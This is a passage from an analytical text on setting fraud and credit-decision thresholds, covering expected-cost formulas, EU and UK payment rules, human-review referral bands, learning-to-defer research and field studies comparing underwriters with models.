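The request costs $1 in inconvenience, and 30% of fraudsters get past it. A hold for review costs $8, and the analyst wrongly releases 5% of frauds. The bank finds the threshold between two responses by setting their expected costs equal. If p is the probability of fraud and a missed fraud costs $1,000, the threshold between a request and a hold is where 1 + 300p = 8 + 50p, so p = 2.8%.

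If the bank could only allow or block, its threshold for blocking would be 40 / 1,040, or 3.8%. The two milder responses raise that threshold to 36%, so most customers who would have been blocked now face a question or a delay. A bank that thinks it blocks too many honest customers may therefore gain more from improving a milder response than from moving its threshold.

The available responses vary with the type of payment. A card issuer can't hold a purchase at the checkout, so in this example it would have to switch from asking to blocking at 11.5%. The example also assumes that an analyst is free to review every held payment. When there are more alerts than analysts can review, the team has to rank them.

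### Scams that the customer authorises

In an authorised scam, the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. The EBA reported that this kind of manipulation was increasing, while strong authentication remained effective against the older types of fraud it was meant to stop. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 at €2.5 billion, up 24% in a year, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%.

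Asking for more authentication is useless against such a scam, because the person who answers really is the customer. In the table above, the cost of a fraud after a request would rise from $301 to $1,001, so the request would never be the cheapest response.

Review also becomes less reliable, because a fraudster may have coached the customer to tell the bank that she is paying a builder. If the analyst releases half of the scams instead of 1 in 20, the threshold for a hold is 1.6%. The bank should block at 5.9% instead of 36%, because talking to the customer stops fewer scams.

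A serious objection is that the bank would be overruling an adult who has confirmed how she wants to spend her own money. The $40 cost of a block is probably too low, since an honest customer might lose a house purchase because of one. Blocking may also fail if she sends the money from another bank an hour later. A better review, in which the analyst asks how the payment came about instead of just asking her to confirm it, would raise the blocking threshold again.

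### Late and missing labels

An issuer that evaluates its threshold too soon will overestimate the share of fraud it catches. In the opening example, 200 frauds went through. If only 80 of those cardholders have complained by the end of the month, the issuer counts 880 frauds in total and concludes that it caught 91% of them. Investment scams can take much longer to surface, because the victim may believe for months that her money is growing.

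A blocked payment stays unlabelled if the cardholder never replies to the fraud team. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,995 wrongly flagged customers had their payments blocked, used another card and ignored the message. If the issuer records those payments as fraud, it counts 1,800 true alerts instead of 800 and reports a precision of 31%. A model trained on those records will learn to block more customers like these 1,000. The issuer should record unanswered cases as unknown.

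*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that scores decisions in money, which avoids guessing whether declined purchases were fraudulent. An accepted purchase counts as revenue or a loss, and a declined one counts as zero. But the zero leaves out the future business lost when a wrongly blocked customer leaves.

A firm can make it harder for thieves to stay just under the threshold by combining several signals and by randomly reviewing a few payments below it, so that no amount is certain to go unchecked.

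### Testing a new threshold

The safest test is *shadow running*, in which the firm keeps using the old threshold to make decisions and records what the new one would have done. This shows how many more alerts analysts would get. Once fraud reports arrive, it also shows how much fraud a stricter threshold would have caught. Like a lender's past records, shadow running can't test a looser threshold. It also can't show how customers or fraudsters would respond.

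A firm can estimate how much fraud falls just below its alert threshold by having analysts check a random sample of those payments. In the opening example, a sample of 400 of the 4,196 payments between the two thresholds should contain about 19 frauds, giving a 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate of roughly 3% to 7%. This would confirm that fraud is concentrated in this band, but the interval includes the break-even rate of 4.8%, so the sample wouldn't show whether the extra alerts are worthwhile. To determine that, the issuer needs a larger sample or better estimates of its costs.

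A firm can also measure precision by letting through a small random share of the payments it would normally block. If the issuer blocks all 5,795 flagged payments in a month and releases 1% of them at random, it allows about 58 payments, including about 8 frauds that cost $1,600. That is too few payments to measure precision well, but a year gives nearly 700, enough to estimate a true precision of 14% as between about 11% and 16%. The firm should cap the amount of any payment it releases, though the results then apply only to payments under the cap.

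A firm that adapts lenders' champion and challenger tests to fraud thresholds should randomize by customer rather than by payment, because a blocked payment affects what the customer does next. A small trial will also tend to understate the fraud that a looser threshold attracts, because thieves are unlikely to notice it on 1% of accounts but will find it once it applies to all of them.

### European rules on authentication

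*Strong customer authentication* is a check that uses two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. European payment firms must normally apply it to online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets them skip it for payments that they judge to be low-risk. The firm's real-time analysis must have found nothing abnormal, the payment must be under a ceiling, and the firm's fraud rate must be no higher than a reference rate:

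| Payments up to | Reference rate for cards | Reference rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* requires a firm to divide the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over 90 days. The firm must count stolen money as fraud even if it later recovered the money.

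The firm still chooses its own score threshold, but the reference rate can change how much a missed fraud costs it. Suppose a firm handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter and €50,000 of that is fraud, a rate of 0.05%. It can skip authentication on payments up to €250, but another €11,000 of fraud would take it over the reference rate. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a guide to the draft rules, explained that a firm loses the exemption if it exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters. Close to that rate, a €200 fraud can therefore cost the firm more than €200, so the firm has reason to block payments at lower fraud probabilities than the formula suggests.

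Consult Hyperion also noted that a firm could have many small frauds and still qualify, because the fraud rate is a share of value. The amount-based threshold is also looser for small payments, so a firm that follows both may give little attention to small thefts.

*Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that the EBA and ECB found higher fraud rates on payments without strong authentication in every country. Since firms are supposed to exempt their safest payments, this is good evidence that authentication prevents fraud. It is weaker evidence about the risk-analysis exemption, because the comparison includes other unauthenticated payments, such as merchant-initiated ones. A&O Shearman suggests that the large number of fraudulent card payments may mean that fraudsters exploit the exemptions, but that number alone can't show this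 because the total number of card payments is also large.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The European Union is about to replace the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the regulation in October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reported that Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, and that the main fraud rules would take effect sometime around November 2028 to January 2029 if the regulation was published in early 2027.

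The compromise text released by the Council of the EU (2026) in April contains no reference fraud rates. The EBA must draft standards covering the exemptions and how firms calculate their fraud rates within a year of the regulation's entry into force, so firms cannot yet know whether 0.06% will still be the limit for a €250 card payment. Under the text, an honest customer bears none of the loss when a firm uses an exemption to skip authentication. If the recipient's firm chose the exemption, it must compensate the payer's firm.

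For other payments, the text sets the threshold at "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. A bank that has such reasons must suspend the payment, and if it doesn't, an honest customer bears no loss. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself to meet the threshold, and a bank generally may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the conditions of the customer's contract.

These duties may conflict with the amount-based formula. With a flat cost of $10, a bank using the formula would block a $1,000 payment that has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The text sets no minimum probability, but a bank would struggle to argue that such a small chance objectively justifies suspicion. For large payments, the legal threshold is therefore likely to be higher than the economic one, and banks will need specific grounds, such as other victims' reports about the recipient's account.

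The rule also restricts testing. A bank that let through a random share of the payments it had good reason to suspect would breach its duty to suspend them and would also have to pay for the frauds. It could still run such tests on payments it suspects less strongly.

The bank that receives the money may return the payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and must return it if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible".

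The usefulness of a hold depends on how much time the bank has. For an ordinary transfer, the bank has until the end of the next business day to reach the customer and decide. For an instant transfer, it must give notice of a refusal within 10 seconds, so it has to decide from the data it already has. This largely rules out the options in the middle rows of the earlier table, leaving the bank to either allow or refuse the transfer.

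Victims of authorised scams get a limited right to a refund, which covers fraudsters who impersonate the customer's own payment firm but, according to The Paypers, not investment scams, romance scams or fake police officers. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) says the customer must report the fraud promptly to the firm and the police, and the firm can refuse a refund if it proves the customer was grossly negligent. In a romance scam, the bank may therefore lose nothing until it has objectively justified reasons for suspicion, at which point it seems to bear the loss of the whole payment. A bank that considers only its own costs might prefer not to look hard for such reasons. The text counters this by making the bank liable if it fails to monitor a payment and by requiring it to prove that it monitored the payment.

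### Reimbursement and delay in the UK

The UK spreads the cost of scams more widely. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. For a £1,000 scam, *A* is therefore about £500 for the sending firm, and if a wrongful block costs it £10, its threshold is 2%. The receiving firm stands to lose the same amount, so it has a reason to look for accounts that collect money from strangers and are emptied straight away.

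Another change that month allows the sending firm to delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or someone else. This makes holds more practical against scams, because a customer may need more than one conversation before she doubts the person advising her. A mistaken hold can also do more harm when it lasts longer. A home buyer can lose her purchase because of a four-day delay, so a firm shouldn't use the same $8 estimate for a delay of an hour and one of most of a week.

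### Closing or refusing an account

Closing an account is the harshest response, and it requires evidence about the customer rather than about a single payment. An account holder whose transfer looks suspicious may be committing fraud or may equally be a victim of it.

Suppose that leaving a fraudster's account open would cost $6,000, and that closing an honest customer's account would cost the bank $300 in lost profit. Under the formula, the bank should close an account when the probability of fraud reaches 4.8%. But an honest customer might lose another $2,000 through missed rent, late wages and weeks without a card. If the bank includes that loss, the threshold rises to 2,300 / 8,300, or 28%. Because most of the harm from a wrongful closure falls on the customer, a bank that minimises only its own costs will close too many accounts.

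Alves and colleagues point out that a false fraud flag on an application can leave a person without a bank account or access to credit. Models trained on their dataset tend to raise more false alerts for applicants aged 50 or over. The data show how a single threshold can affect one age group more than another, but because they are synthetic, they don't establish how often this happens at real banks.

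Under the new European regulation, payment firms will have to share information about suspected fraudsters. The Council's text bars a firm from closing an account or turning away a prospective customer solely because of information from another firm, unless it has assessed that information itself. Without this rule, one bank's false positive could shut a person out of several banks at once. How well the rule protects people will depend on how carefully firms assess the information, and it would add little if analysts simply confirmed what the other bank reported.

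Outsiders will still find it hard to judge how often firms wrongly block payments or close accounts. The text requires payment firms to report the number and value of the fraudulent payments they refund and of those they refuse to refund. It doesn't mention legitimate payments they blocked or honest customers whose accounts they closed, although the EBA could add these when it drafts the reporting standards. Otherwise, a firm that lowers its blocking threshold will look better in the official statistics no matter how many legitimate payments it blocks.

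## Choosing which cases go to a human reviewer

The lender in the earlier example approves everyone who scores 565 or more and refuses everyone else. It could also pay underwriters to read some of the files, as the bank in the fraud example holds some transfers for an analyst. It would then have to decide which files are worth a reviewer's time.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the rule that a system should refer a case whenever the expected cost of deciding it automatically exceeds the cost of referring it. Researchers call this the *reject option*, a confusing name in lending because the system is declining to decide the case, not turning down the applicant.

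The simplest version treats every mistake as equally bad. If a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs *c*, the system should refer cases whose probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c* (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). With *c* at 0.2, that band runs from 20% to 80%. Outside the band, the exact probability doesn't matter, since the system makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. The probabilities therefore mainly need to be accurate near the edges of the band.

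Approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay cost a lender different amounts, so it needs the general form of the rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives for any measure of loss. Approving an applicant with default probability *p* costs the lender an average of $5,400*p*, and refusing her costs an average of $600(1 − *p*) in lost profit. If a review costs $30, both decisions cost more than a review when *p* is between 0.56% and 95%. The lender would therefore have to review everyone who scored between 417 and 652 on its scorecard.

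The band is so wide because the calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so a referral costs only $30. Leitão and colleagues describe the usual objection, that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person. The person might be more useful on a case where the model is fairly confident but people do better.

### The band when reviewers make mistakes

Let *s* be the share of future defaulters whom the reviewer refuses, and *w* the share of good borrowers whom she refuses by mistake. With a gain of G on a good loan and a loss of L on a bad one, the expected profit from each choice is:

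Approve: (1 − p) × G − p × L

Refuse: 0

Review: (1 − p) × (1 − w) × G − p × (1 − s) × L − c

Suppose the reviewer refuses half of the loans that would default and 15% of those that would be repaid. Approving is then worth 600 − 6,000p, and reviewing is worth 510(1 − p) − 2,700p − 30, or 480 − 3,210p. Reviewing beats approving when

480 − 3,210p > 600 − 6,000p

which means p is above 120 / 2,790, or 4.3%. It beats refusing when 480 − 3,210p is above zero, which means p is below 15%. The referral band therefore covers scores from 552 to 591, with the old cut-off of 565 inside it.

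| Default probability | Profit if approved | Profit if reviewed | Gain from review over the best automatic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $480 | $416 | −$64 |
| 5% | $300 | $320 | $20 |
| 8% | $120 | $223 | $103 |
| 10% | $0 | $159 | $159 |
| 12% | −$120 | $95 | $95 |
| 14% | −$240 | $31 | $31 |
| 20% | −$600 | −$162 | −$162 |

Reviewing safe applicants loses money even though it stops some defaults. Among 1,000 applicants with a default probability of 2%, the reviewer prevents 10 defaults, which saves $54,000. She also turns away 147 people who would have repaid, which costs $88,200, and the reviews cost another $30,000.

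A weaker reviewer might catch only 30% of future defaulters and wrongly refuse 25% of good borrowers. Reviewing is then worth 420 − 4,230p. This is better than approving outright only if p is above 10.2%, and better than refusing outright only if p is below 9.9%. No probability meets both conditions, so the lender shouldn't refer anyone to this reviewer.

The gain from review always peaks at the break-even probability, where it equals

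(s − w) × G × L / (G + L) − c

In the example, G × L / (G + L) is $540. The better reviewer has a gap of 35 percentage points between s and w, so her review gains $189, or $159 after subtracting its $30 cost. The weaker reviewer has a gap of 5 points, so a review gains only $27, which is less than it costs. The gap must be above 5.6 points for a review to be worth its cost at any point on the scale. Strictness alone adds nothing, because a reviewer who refuses 40% of both good and bad borrowers has a gap of zero.

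The lender has to measure that gap among applicants with the same score. An underwriter who refuses people because of missed payments will seem skilled when all applicants are compared, since people who have missed payments do default more. But if the score already accounts for missed payments, she may be no better than chance at predicting which of two applicants who both score 565 will default.

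Using the same s and w at every score is a simplification. Files scored at 2% mostly look clean, so the reviewer might wrongly refuse only 3% of the good borrowers there instead of 15%. Reviewing each file would then be worth $486, slightly more than approving it unread. A lender should estimate both rates separately for several score ranges, although selective labels make this hard.

Fraud teams face the reverse problem because their reviewers mostly release cases that the system has flagged. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When the analysts have time to review only 12% of alerts, the team as a whole detects 97.1% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When they review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss some real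 attacks. These percentages come from a model of cyber defence, but the same trade-off applies to any fraud team whose analysts can release a payment.

### More cases than reviewers

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications a day at each of five default probabilities: 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. All 500 are worth reviewing, but the underwriters can read only 200. If they start with the riskiest applications, they read those at 14% and 12%, and the reviews gain about $12,500. If they start with the applications where a review gains most, they read those at 10% and 8% and gain about $26,200.

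The lender can set a minimum gain for a review and raise it until the staff can handle all the files that qualify. A minimum of $95 narrows the review band from 4.3–15% to about 7.7–12%. Adding staff to review the next 100 files a day, at 12%, would gain nearly $9,500 a day after the cost of the reviews. If some files take much longer than others, the lender should rank them by gain per hour of review.

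Fraud researchers often rank cases by risk instead. *DKFraudNet*, for example, evaluates a fraud model by the share of users that staff must check, starting with the riskiest, to find a given share of the fraudsters. This order is right when every user who isn't reviewed is let through and every fraud costs about the same, but wrong when the system can block the most obvious frauds on its own or when the amounts differ. An analyst should review a 5% chance of losing $1,000 before a 20% chance of losing $50, because the expected loss is $50 in the first case and $10 in the second.

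When there are more alerts than analysts can handle, some get no review, and the firm's rule for expired alerts makes the decision. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated this for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank there can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the money goes through if nobody has decided by then. The alerts provide enough work for about five analysts, and the results change sharply once the team is smaller than that:

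| Analysts | Alerts that expire with a fixed threshold | Alerts that expire if the threshold rises with the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% |

The drawback of raising the threshold as the queue grows is that the bank passes more transfers without an alert. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the flexible one. Part of that difference arose because only the fixed rule blocked the highest-scoring transfers without a review. With three analysts, victims lost about 32% under either rule.

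Under the fixed rule, Zeimarani and colleagues cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2% by scheduling analysts to match the arrival of alerts, instead of spreading the same total hours evenly over the day. Halving the team reduced the number of legitimate transfers refused in 20 days from 404 to 127, because fewer alerts reached an analyst who could refuse the transfer. A manager who judged the team by customer complaints might therefore have thought its work was improving, even though it was reviewing fewer alerts.

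The simulation assumes that a typical review takes six minutes and that analysts stop 55% of scams in which the victim sends the money and 85% of account takeovers. Different assumptions would change the percentages, but any team that receives alerts faster than it can review them will build up a queue until alerts expire. The flexible rule also failed when the fraud model was much noisier. So many transfers scored near the maximum that the rule reached its ceiling of 0.999 and could not become stricter, and about 99% of alerts expired. A firm that uses such a rule also needs a way to choose between cases with tied scores.

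Average workload is a poor guide to how many reviewers a firm needs. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, tested a system that approved, referred or blocked European card payments. Reviewers had to handle 46% of payments on average, but a team able to handle 50% would have had too much work in about 41% of the hourly periods.

### Matching cases to reviewers

A referral band treats all reviewers as interchangeable. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that assign cases by estimating where each reviewer makes mistakes. One model predicts whether the application is fraudulent, and another uses past decisions to predict whether a given analyst would judge it correctly. The case then goes to whichever analyst or model is most likely to be right.

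The early methods suit fraud teams badly. Leitão and colleagues note that these methods need a human decision on every training case, whereas analysts might see only 5% of purchases, and those are not chosen at random. The methods also ignore workload, so an analyst who was better than everyone else would get every case. Some train the fraud model to specialise in the cases it is expected to keep, which makes it unreliable on the rest if the analysts are away. In tests on images, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) found that standard methods sent people far more cases than its own approach, which referred between 49% and 64% of cases.

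*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method designed to deal with several of these problems. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, weights mistakes by their cost, and assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within a limit for each analyst. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on the first case and 90% on the second, Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time, and each can take one case. Giving Ana the first case because she is best at it leaves Ben with the second, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises the average to 90%.

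The tests used synthetic applications for bank accounts, nine analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error costs. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst and cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The results for the six scenarios suggest that the baseline for this figure is One-vs-All, a rival learning-to-defer method. Compared with random assignment, the average cut was about 13%, although in one scenario DeCCaF did no better than random. When wrongful refusals had the lowest cost, its ranking of analyst decisions by how likely they were to be correct was worse than chance. Each analyst and the model had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the tests compare ways of dividing the alerts but don't show how many should go to people.

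Tests on the FiFAR dataset gave a less favourable result a year earlier. Alves and colleagues used its records of decisions by 50 analysts to run 300 tests with varying workloads and absences. On their measure of loss, the model alone scored 918. Referring cases to random analysts reduced the loss to about 750, while choosing analysts by their predicted skill reduced it only to about 780. The researchers suggest that the training data held too few frauds to show which analysts were good at spotting them. Choosing by predicted skill did work better than random choice when the analysts followed simpler patterns, such as basing decisions on only a few features.

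Both studies used simulated analysts. The researchers generated each decision by taking the correct answer and flipping it with a probability that depended on the details of the application. DeCCaF therefore had to learn a formula, but a real analyst's mistakes may not follow one, or may follow one that changes as she gains experience. Alves and colleagues say that synthetic analysts cannot replace real ones and that a firm would need its own staff's decisions to train a working system.

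Later research is partly based on real reviewers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates experts whose skill changes over time, using the accuracy records of real people who labelled images. Kesgin's *HCCD-DS v2* (2026) offers a new benchmark for health care, cybersecurity and connected devices, but it also uses simulated users. Public datasets of real decisions tend to be small. In one that Alves and colleagues examined, 170 people labelled an average of 87 tweets each for hate speech, which is very little data for learning one person's habits.

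To test whether such a method works with its own analysts, a fraud team can assign half its alerts at random and half by predicted skill, then compare the cost of the mistakes in each half. It should keep assigning some alerts at random afterwards. As Alves and colleagues point out, a system like DeCCaF may give the best analyst the hardest cases, and her results will then look worse than those of analysts who got easy ones.

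### Other reasons to refer a case

A score-based band assumes that the score is equally informative for everyone. For an applicant with no credit history, a predicted default rate of 8% may be little more than the average for that group. A review is worth more if the underwriter can obtain missing documents, such as bank statements or payslips, because that widens the gap between s and w. If she can only reread the same incomplete form, the review adds cost and delay.

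Unusual applications raise a similar problem. A model trained on salaried employees may give a precise-looking but unreliable score to someone who lives on the proceeds of a business she has just sold. A firm can measure how much each application differs from the training data and refer the most unusual ones to a reviewer, whatever their scores.

A larger loan makes each review more valuable but only slightly widens the band of default probabilities in which review is worthwhile. If the example loan were ten times as large, with a gain of $6,000 and a loss of $54,000, the band would widen from 4.3–15% to 3.3–15.8%, while the gain from a review at the break-even probability would rise from $159 to $1,860. Below 3.2%, even a free review would lose money, because the reviewer would turn away too many good borrowers. Lenders should therefore review large loans inside the band first. Referring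 large loans outside it makes sense only if a senior underwriter or a more thorough review does better than the rates assumed here, or if a single default could endanger the lender.

Customers who ask for a review can have any score, so the firm has to reserve reviewers' time for them. Some have information that the model lacked, such as a correction to their credit file. A later section covers the legal right to a review.

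A firm should also refer a random sample of the cases it would otherwise decide automatically, to find out whether its automatic decisions are any good. Deng makes such audits a condition of automation. In an example from online shopping, reviewers had found 85 frauds in 6,643 audits, a rate of 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%, just within the 2% limit, so the system could keep approving payments with fraud scores up to 0.0373. In the next period, it approved 2,777 payments automatically and left 490 to reviewers, who also audited 308 of the approved ones.

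Those audits use the same staff whom automation is meant to relieve. On the shopping data, auditing 5% of payments left reviewers with 27.0% of all cases, because the system had too little evidence to automate more. The share fell to 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, then rose to 37.6% at a rate of 30% because of the added audits. Stricter limits on the fraud rate require far more audits. By Deng's formula, 149 audits that find no fraud are enough to show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is at most 2%, but showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

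Deng simulated the audits on public datasets with known answers, so the simulated auditors made none of the mistakes real auditors would. Audits also go out of date. The shopping evidence was 15 days old on average, and Deng proves that old audits cannot guarantee today's fraud rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast that rate changes.

### When an AI agent reads the file first

A firm can also put a language-model agent between the score and the reviewer. The agent might collect a customer's payment history, compare the documents, close the alerts that look harmless and pass on the rest with a summary. The Bank of England's survey found that a low share of firms had broadly autonomous agents, but sorting alerts is a narrower job, so that figure doesn't show how many firms use agents for it.

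Like a human reviewer, the agent must be able to tell good cases from bad ones among those with the same score. It adds nothing if it only restates the data behind the score. It is more likely to help when it reads material the scoring model never used, such as letters, invoices or notes of earlier calls.

The earlier fraud team gets 200 alerts a day, of which 30 are real frauds. If an agent closes 120 of them, including 3 frauds, the analysts are left with 80 alerts and precision rises from 15% to 34%. If a review costs $8, the agent saves $960 a day before its own running costs. Assuming the analysts would have caught all three frauds, the agent saves money overall only if those frauds cost less than $320 each on average.

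The firm won't know that the agent misses 3 frauds a day unless someone checks the alerts it closes. If analysts recheck 20 random ones a day, they will have checked 400 after 20 working days and should have found about 10 frauds. That would put the fraud rate among closed alerts between roughly 1.4% and 4.5%. At the upper figure, the agent would be missing more than 5 frauds a day, so the firm may want a larger sample before it lets the agent close more alerts.

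The analysts' remaining cases will also be harder on average, because the agent has removed the easy ones. Their error rate may rise even if their skill hasn't changed, so the firm should estimate s and w again before it resets the band. The agent's summaries need checking too, because an analyst who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. The firm can test this by giving some analysts the file without the summary and comparing how many frauds each group finds.

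## What human reviewers add and what they lose

Researchers have run experiments with working lenders and fraud analysts to test whether people can improve on a model's score. In one, lenders did better when they could adjust a model's recommendation. In another, a model working alone did better than a lender's underwriters.

### How strong a reason has to be

A reviewer who sees the model's result should override it only if she has learned something strong enough to move the applicant across the cut-off. For the lender with a break-even probability of 10%, the odds of default at the cut-off are 1 to 9. An applicant whom the model puts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, so approving her makes sense only if the new fact lowers those odds by a factor of at least 2.25. To do that, the fact must be at least 2.25 times as common among people who repay as among people who default.

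| Model's default probability | Override | How common the new fact must be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refuse | 2.1 times as common among defaulters |
| 15% | Approve | 1.6 times as common among good borrowers |
| 20% | Approve | 2.25 times as common among good borrowers |
| 40% | Approve | 6 times as common among good borrowers |

These ratios apply to people with the same score, so a reviewer shouldn't double-count anything the score already includes, such as years of employment. A fact outside the model's data, such as a new contract that will double the applicant's income, is more likely to justify an override.

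### Lenders who could adjust the credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time. Credit2B recommends a credit limit for each customer, and the suppliers' own rules restricted how far staff could depart from it.

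In November 2018 the researchers randomly split 428 of these lenders, with nearly 500,000 borrowers between them, into two groups. One group's screen showed a slider set to the recommended limit and an instruction to move it if the lender had expertise or private information about the customer. The other group kept the old screen. Neither group knew about the experiment.

For the lenders with the slider, the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended widened by about 18 percentage points more than in the other group. Their total lending didn't change, because they balanced a few large increases with many small cuts.

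Their loans also performed better over the next two months. They had a 13% larger reduction in late payment, measured as the share of a loan that was on time one month and up to 30 days overdue the next. Their borrowers' average credit score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 0 to 100.

The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Among listed companies, and among private ones that did use social media, the two groups performed about equally well. This is probably because the model had little information about the least visible firms, while a supplier that dealt with them regularly knew a good deal. One customer had promised a supplier that it would pay in the end because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. A note like that can be useful, but it wouldn't appear in a company's accounts.

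Discretion made credit quality worse where several lenders competed for the same borrower. Those borrowers' credit scores fell by 1.2 points more in the slider group. However, the slider group's total orders grew by 68% more than the other group's, so the lenders may have accepted extra risk to win sales. The order data are totals for each lender, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from the riskier customers.

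This is good evidence that discretion can help, but the results cover only two months, and a payment a few days late is much less serious than a default. The researchers also chose which groups of borrowers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although an automated search for the largest effects on lending found similar groups. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Because some lenders in the other group could also depart from the model, the experiment compared more discretion with less. A lender that now allows no discretion might see a larger effect from introducing it, good or bad.

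### A model in place of underwriters

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared human underwriting with full automation. A large American car lender introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it alongside its staff, giving each application a 50% chance of going to the machine. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

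The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, and their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. The profit advantage was about the same among loans whose outcomes the researchers could fully observe.

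The machine's profit advantage was largest among the applicants whom many lenders would send to a human reviewer. After controlling for the features of each loan, it was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. In the journal version of the study, Jansen and colleagues report that the underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened, while the machine's stayed relatively stable.

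The apparent conflict with the trade credit experiment, in which people helped most with the borrowers the model knew least about, may arise because cases can be hard for two different reasons. An obscure company may be hard to score because the model's data lacks facts that the company's supplier may have. A car buyer with a low income and heavy debts may be hard to score because her future is uncertain, even though the lender has a full file. She applies through a dealership, so the underwriter has probably never dealt with her and has to weigh much the same data as the model.

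The car lender's experiment didn't test whether underwriters would improve the machine's decisions by checking them, because each application went to one or the other. Profit per loan also leaves out how many loans each side won, so an underwriter who accepts a lower margin on more loans could earn the lender more in total. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, asked how far the results apply elsewhere and whether better incentives or better use of information explains them.

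### What the reviewer is paid to want

The car lender's figures suggest that incentives explain part of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower's loan was more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan. If they wanted to win as many loans as possible, the easiest to win were those to risky borrowers just below 125%, because the underwriters could still offer them a low rate.

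Loans near that line followed this pattern. Just below 125%, the underwriters' borrowers had weaker credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the machine's, but got lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's advantage in default rates was 8 percentage points larger just below the line than elsewhere. Its profit advantage there was 7.5 points, nearly three times the overall figure. The line changed how people behaved on either side of it, as the 620 score did in American mortgages.

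The trade creditors had more reason to be careful, since their own firms would lose money if a customer didn't pay. They also worked within a roughly fixed total amount of credit, so raising one customer's limit usually meant cutting another's. An underwriter who can approve every appealing applicant has less reason to compare them.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same two influences at a Chinese lender to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. According to the conference slides *Discussion*, the researchers identified soft information from the officers' written comments on matters such as business prospects, family support and explanations of lawsuits.

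That company didn't assign loans at random. The slides *The value of Man in AI and Man* show that people made the decisions until 2020, the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers then began deciding with its recommendations. Simply comparing the three periods would mix the effect of the officers with that of the economy. The finding about soft information is more useful because it comes from comparing loans on which officers had more to add with loans on which they had less.

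### How much to show a reviewer, and how

A reviewer with access to more information doesn't always use it. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine learning model was much better than loan officers at using hard information, such as figures from bank accounts. The officers concentrated on a few conspicuous signals, such as large jumps in cash flow. But they used those signals to decide where to ask for more soft information, which people were better at doing. A lender can therefore have the model weigh the figures and an officer ask the applicant why last month's takings tripled.

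In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators saw, whether they worked with the model, and whether the model came with explanations. Evaluators added value when they had both a large volume of information and the model's explanations, but neither was enough by itself. Their predictions became more accurate and their gender bias fell, which Lu and Zhang attribute to deeper engagement and rethinking.

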